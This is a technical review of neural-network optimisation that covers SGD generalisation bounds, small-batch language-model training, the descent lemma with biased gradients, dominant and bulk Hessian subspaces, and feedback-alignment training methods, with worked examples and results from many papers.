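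*Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) points out that this bound gives an error on new data of order 1/√n at best, even if some choice of weights has no error. Its own analysis improves this to 1/n by using a more refined measure of stability.

For non-convex losses between 0 and 1, Hardt and colleagues require the learning rate at step t to be at most c/t. If β is the largest curvature of any example's loss, then apart from constants

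ε ≤ T^(βc/(βc + 1)) / n

Here the proof does use random sampling. SGD usually makes many updates before it first reaches the example that differs, and by then the learning rate has shrunk. After ten passes over 50,000 examples, the formula gives about 0.014 if βc = 1. But if the curvature is 100, βc = 1 allows a learning rate of only 0.00001 at step 1,000, far below what practitioners use. With βc = 20 the formula gives about 5, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

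The bound also doesn't depend on whether the labels are true or random. Zhang and colleagues' networks memorised random labels with the same learning rate and only a small constant factor more updates than true labels required. Any valid bound must allow a large gap for those runs, so this one can't guarantee a small gap for the runs with true labels. The bound doesn't imply that shorter training always gives better results, because it limits only the gap between the two losses, and the loss on new data can fall while that gap widens. In *Train longer, generalize better*, more updates raised validation accuracy.

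### Language models with very small batches

Most language-model pretraining makes close to a single pass over the data, so a lower loss on held-out text mainly reflects more progress in optimisation. Results from 2025 on small batches are therefore mostly about optimisation speed. They do not show that small batches find solutions that generalise better at the same training loss.

In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens, in batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. They tuned SGD, Adam and two other optimisers separately at each batch size. All four did best with the smallest batches, where their results were similar. The differences grew with batch size.

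Vyas and colleagues ranked batch sizes in the opposite order from Marek and colleagues because they compared runs with equal numbers of steps. Marek and colleagues compared runs with equal numbers of tokens, so a run with a batch size of one made 512 times as many updates as a run with a batch size of 512. Less noise can improve each step, but a small-batch run can still reach a better final result by taking more steps.

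Adam needed an adjustment to work well with tiny batches. It divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. At a common setting, β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's contribution to this average halves after about 13.5 updates. Those updates cover about 6,900 sequences with batches of 512, but fewer than 14 with batches of one. Marek and colleagues kept the half-life constant in tokens, which raises β₂ to about 0.9999 for batches of one. When they reproduced an earlier experiment in which small batches had done worse, this change alone made the smallest batches perform as well as the larger ones.

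They also trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters using plain SGD, with a batch size of one and no momentum. It matched a standard baseline trained with a batch size of 512 and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. But they tried four learning rates for SGD while using published settings for the baseline. When they tuned the learning rate of every optimiser on a 124-million-parameter model, SGD did slightly worse than AdamW.

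Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, reached similar conclusions about SGD with momentum. When they trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens, SGD matched Adam at a batch size of 64 but fell increasingly far behind at 256 and 1,024. SGD's disadvantage was therefore smallest at the batch size with the most gradient noise, which is evidence against the theory that this noise is why SGD performs poorly on language models. With more updates, SGD also caught up at larger batch sizes. They conclude that SGD converges slowly with large batches, whereas Adam can use the more accurate gradients to make faster progress per step.

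SGD with momentum did better than Adam in two longer runs, one using a 410-million-parameter model with batches of 8 and the other a 1-billion-parameter model with batches of 16. But Srećković and colleagues kept Adam's β₂ at 0.95 throughout, and Marek and colleagues' results suggest that this is too low for such small batches. Part of SGD's lead may therefore come from Adam's settings.

Plain SGD saves memory because it doesn't store running averages for each weight, but very small batches leave much of a processor's capacity unused. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that fully uses the hardware, which can be a few thousand tokens on a single device and many millions on a large cluster.

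## How far an update can point from the gradient

Training can succeed even when each batch contains a single sequence of text, so individual updates can be very inaccurate. Whether an inaccurate step still lowers the loss depends on its angle to the true gradient and on its length. Over many steps, progress also depends on whether the errors cancel and how strongly the loss curves in the directions of those errors.

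### The descent lemma

A step from w to w − ηg changes the loss in two ways. Because of the slope, the loss falls by about η g·∇L. But the slope changes along the way. If the curvature of the loss is never more than β in any direction, this adds back at most half of β times the squared length of the step:

L(w − ηg) ≤ L(w) − η g·∇L + ½βη²‖g‖²

Textbooks call this inequality the descent lemma. If s is the length of the step, η‖g‖, and cos θ is the gradient alignment, the loss falls by at least

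s‖∇L‖ cos θ − ½βs²

For small s, the second term is much smaller than the first. Any update with a positive alignment therefore lowers the loss if the step is short enough, namely shorter than 2‖∇L‖ cos θ/β. The guarantee is best at half that length, where the loss falls by at least

‖∇L‖² cos²θ / (2β)

The cosine appears squared because a poorly aligned update goes down a gentler slope and has to be shorter. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and β is 10. An exact gradient step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by at least 0.05. An update with an alignment of 0.1 should have length 0.01, which guarantees a decrease of 0.0005, or 1% as much. If it were as long as the exact step, the slope would lower the loss by 0.01, but the curvature could raise it by 0.05.

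Singhal and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.0003 for steps along random directions. At that alignment, the guaranteed decrease is about one eleven-millionth of that for an exact step.

The guarantee assumes the worst case, where the curvature along the update is β. If the curvature is only c, c replaces β in the formula. If an update has an alignment of 0.1 and the curvature along it is a thousandth of the maximum, it could lower a quadratic loss by ten times the amount guaranteed for the exact step, though it would need to be much longer.

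### Noise averages out, but bias does not

Suppose every update is the true gradient plus an error ten times as long and at right angles to it. Each update then has an alignment of about 0.1 with the gradient. If the errors are independent noise and the gradient hardly changes over 10,000 steps, the gradient parts add up to 10,000 gradient lengths and the errors to only about 1,000, so the combined movement has an alignment of about 0.995. If the error is the same every time, the alignment of the combined movement is still about 0.1.

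For unbiased noise with variance σ², the descent lemma limits the average change in the loss to

−η‖∇L‖² + ½βη²(‖∇L‖² + σ²)

The noise affects only the η² term. Halving the learning rate halves the progress per step but cuts the harm from the noise to a quarter, so a small enough learning rate always leads to progress unless the gradient is zero.

A smaller learning rate does not help in the same way against a bias b. With the update ∇L + b and a learning rate of at most 1/β, the parts of the bound that contain ∇L·b cancel, and the loss falls by at least

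(η/2)(‖∇L‖² − ‖b‖²)

This guarantees progress whenever the bias is shorter than the gradient. Ajalloeian and Stich build their theory of biased SGD on this idea. They assume that

‖b‖² ≤ m‖∇L‖² + ζ²

where m limits the part of the bias that shrinks along with the gradient, and ζ² limits the part that does not.

If ζ is zero and m is below 1, biased SGD can reach the same accuracy as unbiased SGD, but it may need 1/(1 − m) times as many steps, or 1/(1 − m)² times as many if noise is the main obstacle. A network can therefore fit its training data exactly if the bias shrinks with the gradient. The factor 1/(1 − m) agrees with the squared-cosine rule, because a bias of √m times the gradient's length can reduce the squared cosine to 1 − m but no further.

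When training is split across machines, they sometimes send each other only the largest entries of the gradient. The largest 1% of the entries account for at least 1% of the gradient's squared length, so without noise, training takes at most about 100 times as many steps as it would with the full gradient. The slowdown can be much smaller if a few entries are far larger than the rest. For a gradient of (10, 1, 1, 1), the largest entry alone accounts for 97% of the squared length.

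An m below 1 is sufficient but not necessary. An update in the gradient's direction but three times as long has a bias twice as long as the gradient, but dividing the learning rate by three gives the same step as the true gradient would.

A constant bias is more harmful. Suppose the loss is ½cw² and every gradient estimate is too high by 0.5. Training then stops where the true slope is −0.5, because the estimate there is zero. With c = 1, that point is w = −0.5, where the loss is 0.125, and with c = 0.01, it is w = −50, where the loss is 12.5. Changing the learning rate does not move this point.

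Ajalloeian and Stich prove that a bias of this kind generally leaves an error floor. Training can bring the squared length of the gradient down only to about ζ²/(1 − m), and they give an example that shows the floor is unavoidable. If the loss also satisfies ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2λL, as it does in very wide networks, the loss itself falls to at most

ζ² / (2λ(1 − m))

plus a term for noise that shrinks with the learning rate. Without such a condition, training can diverge. For a loss that equals |x| when x is above 1, a constant bias of −2 turns the slope of 1 into −1, so every update moves x further from the minimum. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) extends the theory to a more general class of biases, and its bound for nonconvex losses also has a constant term that a smaller learning rate does not remove.

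Some bias can still be worth accepting if it reduces the noise enough. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) applies this idea to fine-tuning large reasoning models, choosing the gradient estimate that minimises

‖bias‖² + ηβ × variance

In the earlier example with slopes 1, 3, 5 and 7, this sum is 5ηβ for batches of one. Capping the slopes at 4 biases the estimate and changes the sum to 1 + 1.5ηβ. By this measure, the biased estimate is better only when the step size η is large enough that ηβ exceeds about 0.29.

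### The steepest directions hold most of the gradient

The curvature of a neural network's loss varies enormously between directions. In a classifier with k classes, the Hessian typically has about k eigenvalues much larger than the rest. Their eigenvectors span the dominant subspace, and the directions at right angles to it form the bulk subspace. In a network with a million weights and ten classes, the dominant subspace has about ten dimensions and the bulk about 999,990.

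Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the share of the gradient's squared length in the dominant subspace was small at first but quickly rose close to 1. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and an 18-layer residual network with SGD, and computed the gradients and Hessians on the whole training set. After the early rise, the subspace changed little over hundreds of steps or more, even when the eigenvectors within it rotated.

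The cosine between the gradient and its product with the Hessian is high when the gradient lies in the steepest directions. It was 0.86 even for networks trained on random labels, so this alignment is not specific to networks that generalise.

Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning might happen mostly in this small subspace. If the subspace contains nearly the whole gradient, a step that uses only the part of the gradient inside it should lower the loss nearly as much as a full step. They noted that this argument assumes the loss is close to linear over one step.

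### Training without the dominant part

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the suggestion by removing one part of every update. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They trained all three with the squared loss and a constant learning rate.

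At each step they computed the dominant share of the gradient, which is the length of its dominant part divided by its full length. They kept a moving average of this share, weighting the previous average 90% and the new value 10%. When the average passed 0.95, they switched from SGD to updates that used only the dominant part of each batch gradient or, in separate runs, only the bulk part. They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step.

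The training loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly with dominant-only updates, but with bulk-only updates it fell as it did under ordinary SGD. At the switch, training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so both were still far from fitting their data.

From the squared-cosine rule, we would expect the opposite. When the dominant share is 0.95, the dominant part of the true gradient has an alignment of 0.95, and the best step along it guarantees 90% of the decrease of an exact step. The bulk part has an alignment of 0.31 and guarantees only 10%.

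Mini-batch noise caused the high dominant share in these runs. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent at step 20,000, the dominant share quickly fell to almost zero. It rose close to 1 again when they switched from full-batch training to SGD. Smaller batches or more added noise also increased it. Yet the weights followed similar paths with and without mini-batch noise.

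### A valley with steep sides

Song and colleagues reproduce this behaviour with two weights, x and y, and the loss

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

There are two batches, with losses L + 100xy and L − 100xy, and SGD picks one at random for each step. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the updates are

x → 0.9x ∓ 0.01y

y → 0.9999y ∓ 0.01x

where both signs are minus for the first batch and plus for the second. In full-batch training the last terms disappear. From (1, 1), x then shrinks by 10% per step, and after about 66 steps the gradient already points more along y than along x.

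In SGD, the random term keeps x away from zero. Because y changes slowly, the average of x² settles where one step leaves it unchanged:

x² = 0.81x² + 0.0001y²

This makes x typically about 0.02y in size. The slope along x is then about 20 times the slope along y, so the gradient points almost straight along x. At the point (0.01, 0.5), for example, the slopes are 10 and 0.5, and the dominant share is 0.999.

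At this point, a step without noise would lower the loss by 0.0095 through x and by 0.000025 through y. But the noise in x raises the loss by an average of 0.0125 in the same step, which more than cancels the gain along x. The errors in x average to zero, but the loss curves so sharply along x that they still raise it on average. y shrinks by 0.01% per step and halves in about 7,000 steps. If only x were updated, y would stay fixed and the average loss would stop falling.

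The example explains why dominant-only training stalls, but it explains the success of bulk-only training less well. If only y changed, x would stay where it was at the switch, and the loss could never fall below 500x². In the real networks, any such floor was too low to slow bulk-only training noticeably.

In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) calculate how large a step can be on quadratic losses before each part of the update raises the loss on average. At (0.01, 0.5), the same kind of calculation gives a limit of about 0.00008 for the x part and 0.4 for the y part. The learning rate of 0.0001 lies between these limits, so on average the x part raises the loss and the y part lowers it. Deng and colleagues prove that if the steep and flat curvatures differ enough, there are learning rates between the two limits for almost any dominant share below 1.

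A similar picture may apply to language models. Developers often pretrain them with a constant learning rate and then lower it quickly at the end, which makes the loss drop sharply. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, conjecture that the loss resembles a steep valley with a river along the bottom. A high learning rate makes the weights bounce between the sides but carries them along the river faster. Lowering it lets them settle near the bottom. In the two-weight example, cutting the learning rate tenfold lowers the average loss by about 30% within 200 steps, although y hardly moves.

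Their evidence includes the loss measured along straight lines between saved versions of a model. The loss dips and rises again between two versions from the constant phase, as it would across a valley, but falls steadily between two versions from the final phase.

### Where the noise comes from

The valley explains the high dominant share only if the noise moves the weights along the steep directions. Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, found that in image classifiers with ten classes, the nine steepest directions span almost the same space as the nine directions in which the gradients of individual examples vary most. They trace both sets of directions to differences between the classes' average gradients. A batch with more than its share of cat images therefore pushes the weights along some of the steepest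 directions.

They also question how stable the dominant subspace is. Its overlap from one step to the next is close to 1 whenever the steps are short, so they divided the change in the subspace by the distance the weights had moved. By this measure, the nine-dimensional subspace was the only stable one in two small networks. It was not stable in a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, although its overlap between steps was still close to 1.

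In some simple models, learning does happen in the dominant subspace. Gur-Ari and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with two classes of one point each. The gradient always lies in the dominant subspace and every other direction is completely flat, so training only in that subspace would be identical to ordinary training. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) proves that SGD aligns with the steepest directions in certain one- and two-layer classifiers. Song and colleagues point out that these proofs also apply to full-batch training with small steps, but their own networks showed no such alignment when trained that way.

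### The dominant part keeps training stable

Full-batch gradient descent also has a high dominant share at the edge of stability, where the weights swing along the steepest directions without sampling noise. Song and colleagues found that dominant-only updates failed there too and bulk-only updates worked. The same was true for sharpness-aware minimisation.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, scaled the dominant and bulk parts of the update separately in a small transformer trained on SST-2. Multiplying the dominant part by anything from 0.1 to 3 hardly changed the speed of training, but larger values caused more spikes in the loss. Tripling the bulk part alone made training much faster, while tripling both parts made it diverge.

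They turned this into a method that halves the dominant part and quadruples the bulk part. With it, an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 reached in 50 epochs the test accuracy that took SGD with momentum 200. Hessian eigenvectors take a lot of computation to find for language models, so the researchers estimated the dominant subspace from the directions in which recent updates varied most. The method then pretrained models with 72 million and 134 million parameters roughly twice as fast as AdamW. *DOME* (2025) similarly treats the steepest directions as a nuisance to filter out.

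Removing the dominant part completely is riskier. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, left this part out of the updates from the start of training. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, a fully connected network reached test accuracy of 37.6% to 39.6%, depending on the settings, compared with 39.7% for SGD. At higher learning rates, the loss often diverged.

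In a similar experiment on MNIST, the sharpness levelled off under SGD but kept growing under bulk-only updates. This fits edge-of-stability theory, in which swings along the steepest directions limit the growth in sharpness, because bulk-only updates remove those swings.

Zakarin and Singh also varied the size of each part on the CIFAR-10 images. A larger bulk part generally led to lower training loss, but the runs with the highest test accuracies had a relatively large dominant part. The result comes from only one small dataset, and Zhou and colleagues' faster runs did not lose test accuracy. But it shows that the part of an update that is best for fitting the data need not be the best for generalisation.

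### Optimisers that favour the bulk

Common optimisers already change the balance between the dominant and bulk parts of the gradient. Song and colleagues measured how far each optimiser moved the weights along each part, relative to that part's length. For full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, this ratio is 0.01 for both parts. Adding momentum when training the SST-2 transformer raised the ratio to 0.083 for the bulk and lowered it to 0.007 for the dominant part. This happens because successive steps along a valley, in the bulk directions, add up, while swings from side to side, in the dominant directions, largely cancel.

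Muon's updates depart further from the gradient. This optimiser adjusts the momentum for each weight matrix so that its singular values are roughly equal, which prevents a few strong directions from dominating the update. Developers have used it to pretrain large language models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. In *AMUSE*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) examined Muon on a language model with 124 million parameters, taking the 30 steepest directions as the dominant subspace. At step 4,000, the share in this subspace was 0.76 for the current batch's gradient but only about 0.01 for Muon's update.

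These two figures imply that the cosine between the update and the batch gradient is at most about 0.66, yet the model trained well. The measurement does not show that the small dominant share causes Muon's success, because the update also differs from the gradient in other ways. Kim and colleagues also warn that Muon can amplify small errors along steep directions. Their method reduces these errors by computing gradients closer to a running average of the weights.

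### A different meaning of "bulk"

In *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) report a seemingly opposite result, that a network cannot learn in its bulk subspace, but they define the bulk by how the final weights depend on the initial ones. They measure this dependence with the training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial weights. Each singular value of this matrix is the factor by which training magnifies (above 1) or shrinks (below 1) a small difference in the starting weights along some direction.

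Belrose and Scherlis computed this matrix for a network with 4,810 weights that classified small images of digits. About 3,000 of the matrix's singular values were extremely close to 1, and they call the corresponding directions the bulk. Changes in these directions passed through training almost unaltered and had virtually no effect on the network's predictions for test images, though they did affect its output on random noise. Training restricted to the bulk made no progress unless they enlarged it to about 4,000 dimensions. Training restricted to the remaining directions worked about as well as ordinary training.

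The two findings are compatible. With ten classes, 4,800 of this network's 4,810 dimensions would be in the bulk as Song and colleagues define it. Even if those 4,800 included all 3,000 directions of the Jacobian's bulk, the network could still learn in about 1,800 others.

The two definitions of the bulk disagree in the two-weight example. The y direction belongs to the bulk in Song and colleagues' sense because its curvature is a thousandth of that along x. But 20,000 full-batch steps multiply any initial difference in y by 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.14. This factor is well below 1, so y does not belong to the Jacobian's bulk. A third weight with no effect on the loss would belong to both bulks.

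## Training with random feedback weights

Momentum and Muon modify a gradient that backpropagation has computed exactly for the batch. Feedback alignment instead passes errors backwards through random weights, so it never computes that gradient for the hidden layers. Its first updates to those layers are typically almost at right angles to the gradient. Because the random weights stay fixed, the updates are biased, not just noisy. Training can still succeed because the network's forward weights change in a way that reduces the bias.

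Researchers first studied such methods as models of the brain. Backpropagation sends errors back through an exact copy of the forward weights, and neuroscientists doubt that neurons could maintain one. Researchers also have a practical motive, because backpropagation makes each layer wait for the error signal from the layer above it.

### Three ways to pass the error back

Suppose layer l multiplies the previous layer's outputs hₗ₋₁ by a weight matrix Wₗ to get aₗ, then applies a nonlinear function φ. All three methods below change the weights by

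ΔWₗ = −η δₗ hₗ₋₁ᵀ

where δₗ is an error signal with one entry per neuron. At the output, this signal is the slope of the loss with respect to each output, written e. The methods differ only in the signal they give the hidden layers:

| Method | Error signal for hidden layer l |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ φ′(aₗ) |
| Feedback alignment | δₗ = (Bₗ₊₁ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ φ′(aₗ) |
| Direct feedback alignment | δₗ = (Bₗ e) ⊙ φ′(aₗ) |

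The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and φ′ is the slope of φ. Each B is a random matrix that stays fixed throughout training. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) introduced feedback alignment. *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Nøkland, 2016) introduced the direct version, which sends the output error straight to every hidden layer, so all the layers can update at once. The output layer gets its exact gradient in all three methods.

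### How a fixed random matrix can teach

The smallest example has one hidden neuron. The network multiplies its input by w and then by v, and is trained to output 1 when its input is 1. The error is e = vw − 1. Backpropagation changes w by −ηve, whereas feedback alignment changes it by −ηbe, where b is a fixed random number. Both change v by −ηwe.

If b = 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the weights start at w = 0 and v = −0.1, feedback alignment raises w, whereas backpropagation would lower it because v is negative. The loss (half the squared error) at first rises from 0.50 to 0.52. But the update to v is proportional to w, so v increases once w is positive. After five updates v is positive too, and from then on feedback alignment moves w in the same direction as backpropagation would. Training ends at about w = 1.34 and v = 0.75, which fits the example. With b = −1, both weights would have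 ended up negative.

The same thing happens with matrices. Take a linear network with first-layer weights W₁ and output weights W₂, both starting at zero. The first update makes W₁ equal to −ηBexᵀ, so it now contains B. The hidden activity is W₁x, and the next update to W₂ is therefore

−η e (W₁x)ᵀ = η² ‖x‖² e eᵀ Bᵀ

if the error has hardly changed. Over many updates W₂ takes the form MBᵀ, where M is a sum of products of output errors. The signal that backpropagation would send is then W₂ᵀe = BMᵀe, compared with Be for feedback alignment. The two point the same way if M is close to a multiple of the identity matrix.

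Lillicrap and colleagues showed this process by training one layer at a time. They trained the first layer with the output weights frozen, then the output weights with the first layer frozen, then the first layer again. Training the first layer became effective only in the last stage. When they trained all layers of a linear network together, the angle between the two signals started near 90 degrees and soon shrank, though it never reached zero. The loss fell as quickly as with backpropagation. On MNIST, a small nonlinear network had a test error of 2.1% with feedback alignment and 2.4% with backpropagation.

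In feedback alignment, every update is proportional to the output error, so the bias vanishes when the network fits its data exactly and does not create the error floor that a constant bias would. Nøkland reported that direct feedback alignment reached zero training error even in very deep networks, and that its test results were almost as good as backpropagation's for fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR.

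### Aligning, then fitting

Output weights that only copy the feedback weights cannot represent much. Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2020), in *Align, then memorise*, showed that two-layer networks overcome this limit by learning in two phases. They trained a small network to reproduce another network's outputs, with a fresh example at every step. At first the output weights became almost perfectly aligned with the feedback weights, while the test error levelled off. Then the output weights moved partly away again, giving up some alignment to fit the target. The network reached the solution best aligned with the feedback weights among those that were equally good.

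With sigmoid-shaped activation functions, networks the same size as the target always succeeded. ReLU networks sometimes failed, because flipping the signs of a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights changes what the network computes. If the target has two neurons with positive output weights, the learner needs at least two neurons with positive feedback weights. With random signs, the probability of this is 1/4 for a learner with two neurons, 1/2 with three and about 0.96 with eight. Extra neurons therefore help training with random feedback, much as they help ordinary gradient descent avoid bad minima.

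Deeper networks went through the phases one layer at a time, starting near the input. Alignment also depended on the data, because M is close to a multiple of the identity only if the errors at different outputs are uncorrelated and similar in size. When Refinetti and colleagues shuffled many of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network at first gave all ten classes equal probability, which correlated the errors. Alignment began only once the network started to fit the labels.

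Networks can sometimes fit their training data without alignment. *How and When Random Feedback Works* (2021) describes a proof that feedback alignment reaches zero training error in extremely wide networks, although the forward and feedback weights may never align. For example, the output layer can do the fitting. It gets an exact gradient, and with at least as many hidden neurons as training examples, it can usually fit any labels even if the layers below stay random.

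### Feedback that keeps only the signs

A compromise is to copy the sign of each forward weight into the feedback path, but not its size. Qianli Liao and others studied this method in 2016, and *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) applied it to larger image datasets.

If a wide layer's weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the signal passed back through only the signs of the weights has a cosine of √(2/π), or about 0.80, with the signal passed back through the weights themselves. Each further random layer multiplies this by 0.80, which leaves about 0.1 after ten layers. The feedback signs also change with the forward weights, so useful updates do not depend on the forward weights first aligning with the feedback.

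Launay, Poli and Krzakala (2019), in *Principled Training of Neural Networks with Direct Feedback Alignment*, cite results in which sign feedback performs about as well as backpropagation. But like backpropagation, sign feedback needs information about every forward weight, which random feedback was meant to avoid.

### The record on larger tasks

Fixed random feedback did well on small problems, but *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) found that it fell behind backpropagation on harder image tasks and deeper networks. A year later, Launay, Poli and Krzakala trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, with direct feedback alignment. It reached 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is chance, compared with 60% for backpropagation. On ImageNet it reached 0.7%, compared with 75.2%. The learned filters looked random. Launay and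 colleagues suggest that earlier convolutional networks had scored reasonably well because the final classifier can use the features that random filters extract.

Refinetti and colleagues explain why convolutional layers fail to train with random feedback weights. A convolutional layer applies one small filter at every position in the image, so its full weight matrix is mostly zeros, with the same few numbers repeated. Whatever values the filter takes, this matrix cannot resemble a product of random feedback matrices.

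Direct feedback alignment worked better on other architectures. *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* (Launay, Poli and colleagues, 2020) tested eleven architectures on eight tasks. The method matched backpropagation in two of three recommender systems and came close in several networks for graph data. The gap was larger for a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. The table gives the transformer's perplexity on held-out text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

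| Training method | Initial settings | Best settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 34.4 | 29.8 |
| Direct feedback to each transformer block | 95.0 | 52.0 |
| Direct feedback to each layer within the blocks | 182 | 93.3 |

A shallow baseline scored over 400, so the transformer clearly learned something from random feedback. But the better of the two versions still used backpropagation inside each block. The optimiser settings also made a large difference, and those tuned for backpropagation worked badly with random feedback.

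A less accurate method could still be worthwhile if it saved enough computation. Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, using language models with 57 million to 509 million parameters, trained in a single pass over 30 billion tokens. They counted about six operations per parameter per token for backpropagation and four for direct feedback alignment. For each method, they fitted a power law, C^α, to the lowest loss reached with computation C. The exponent α was −0.071 for backpropagation, −0.040 for direct feedback alignment and −0.019 when they trained only the top layer.

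By these fits, lowering the loss by 10% takes 4.4 times as much computation with backpropagation and about 14 times as much with direct feedback alignment, so the gap widens with scale. Direct feedback alignment was never the better choice, even when Filipovich and colleagues counted only two operations per parameter and token, as if special hardware handled the rest. They had also modified the method in several ways to help it, and again used backpropagation inside each block.

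### Preconditioning a misdirected update

Preconditioning multiplies an update by a matrix that rescales some directions relative to others. For an exact gradient g and any positive definite matrix P, the product g·Pg is always positive, so a short step along −Pg lowers the loss. If the update is only an estimate of the gradient, the preconditioned step may raise the loss. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) and the estimate is (2, −1), so the cosine between them is 0.32. Dividing the estimate's second entry by four raises the cosine to 0.61. Dividing the first entry by four instead gives (0.5, −1), and a short step against this vector raises the loss.

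Safaai, Reddy and Sabatini (2026), in *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry*, tested whether preconditioning helps in practice. A layer's update is the product of its error signal and its input activity, so the inputs that vary most dominate it, whether or not they matter for the task. The remedy they tested is to replace an update G by

G (C + λI)⁻¹

where C is the average of hhᵀ over the layer's inputs h, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. If two directions of activity have mean squares of 100 and 1 and λ is 1, this reduces their relative weight in the update from 100 to about 2.

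Safaai and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 for equal amounts of computing time, with ten runs per method. The best form of preconditioning raised the test accuracy of direct feedback alignment from 65.7% to 69.2%, above plain backpropagation's 66.9%. But it also raised backpropagation to 70.0%, so there is no evidence that it corrects a problem specific to random feedback. They had also predicted gains on digits and clothing placed over distracting backgrounds, because the background should dominate the activity, but the experiments did not confirm this prediction.

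Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, found that feedback alignment kept producing nearly the same updates in a network with four convolutional layers. Among 100 successive gradients in the last convolutional layer, the effective number of different directions ended at 12, compared with almost 100 for backpropagation. They argue that so few directions leave the forward weights too little room to continue aligning.

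Muon should help, because it strengthens the weak directions of each update. It raised the network's CIFAR-10 accuracy under feedback alignment from 58.3% to 69.8%, and raised the gradient alignment. Keeping only the strongest few directions removed much of the benefit, even at the same update size. Adding random noise to the updates did not reproduce the benefit, so the extra directions have to come from the error signal. Batch normalisation had a similar effect, and combining it with Muon worked best. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for AlexNet, a convolutional network.

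| Feedback | AdamW | Batch normalisation | Muon | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | 0.1% | 11.3% | 11.7% | 20.2% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.2% | 16.1% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| Backpropagation | 53.0% | 53.1% | 53.2% | 56.6% |

Random feedback can train convolutional networks to some extent, but here it remained 30 points behind. Boeshertz and colleagues acknowledge that batch normalisation also helps training in ways unrelated to the number of directions, which they did not control for.

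### Learning the feedback

The best recent results come from feedback that changes during training. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that no fixed matrix can reproduce the correct feedback for a hidden layer, which depends on the current input because the layers above are nonlinear. They attach a small two-layer network to each hidden layer and train it to predict the label from that layer's activity. The derivative of this small network replaces the random matrix.

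On ImageNet, a 32-layer residual network reached 61.3% accuracy with this method, 44.2% with ordinary direct feedback alignment and 69.2% with backpropagation. For a small vision transformer, the figures were 66.3%, 0.7% and 73.6%. Learning the feedback and making it nonlinear both improved accuracy. In the residual network on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 27.2% with a fixed matrix, 36.4% with a learned matrix, 40.1% with a fixed nonlinear network and 55.4% with a learned one.

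These networks still relied heavily on exact gradients. In the ImageNet runs, Lin and colleagues divided each network into only three modules and used backpropagation within them. Using more modules lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the residual network scored 92.2% with backpropagation throughout, 85.4% with four modules, and 81.5% with sixteen, where every layer got its own feedback.

### An audit of accuracy and cosine

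Papers on random feedback usually present the network's accuracy, and the cosine between its error signals and those of backpropagation, as evidence of learning. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026), in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, showed that both can be reasonably high even when most of the network has learned nothing useful.

They trained residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, on CIFAR-10. A linear layer feeds the image into the blocks, and the last block is followed by layer normalisation and a classifier. For comparison, they trained the same network with its residual blocks frozen at their random starting weights. The table shows results for networks with two blocks. The accuracies are averages over three runs, and the cosines for individual blocks come from a single run.

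| Training method | Test accuracy | Overall cosine | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 60.7% | about 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Feedback alignment | 34.5% | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 29.7% | 0.19 | 0.40 | −0.005 |
| Blocks never trained | 34.9% | – | – | – |

Training the blocks with feedback alignment was no better than leaving them random, and training them with direct feedback alignment was 5.2 points worse. This was despite an accuracy of 34.5%, far above the 10% expected from chance, and a cosine of 0.48, which suggests reasonably good error signals.

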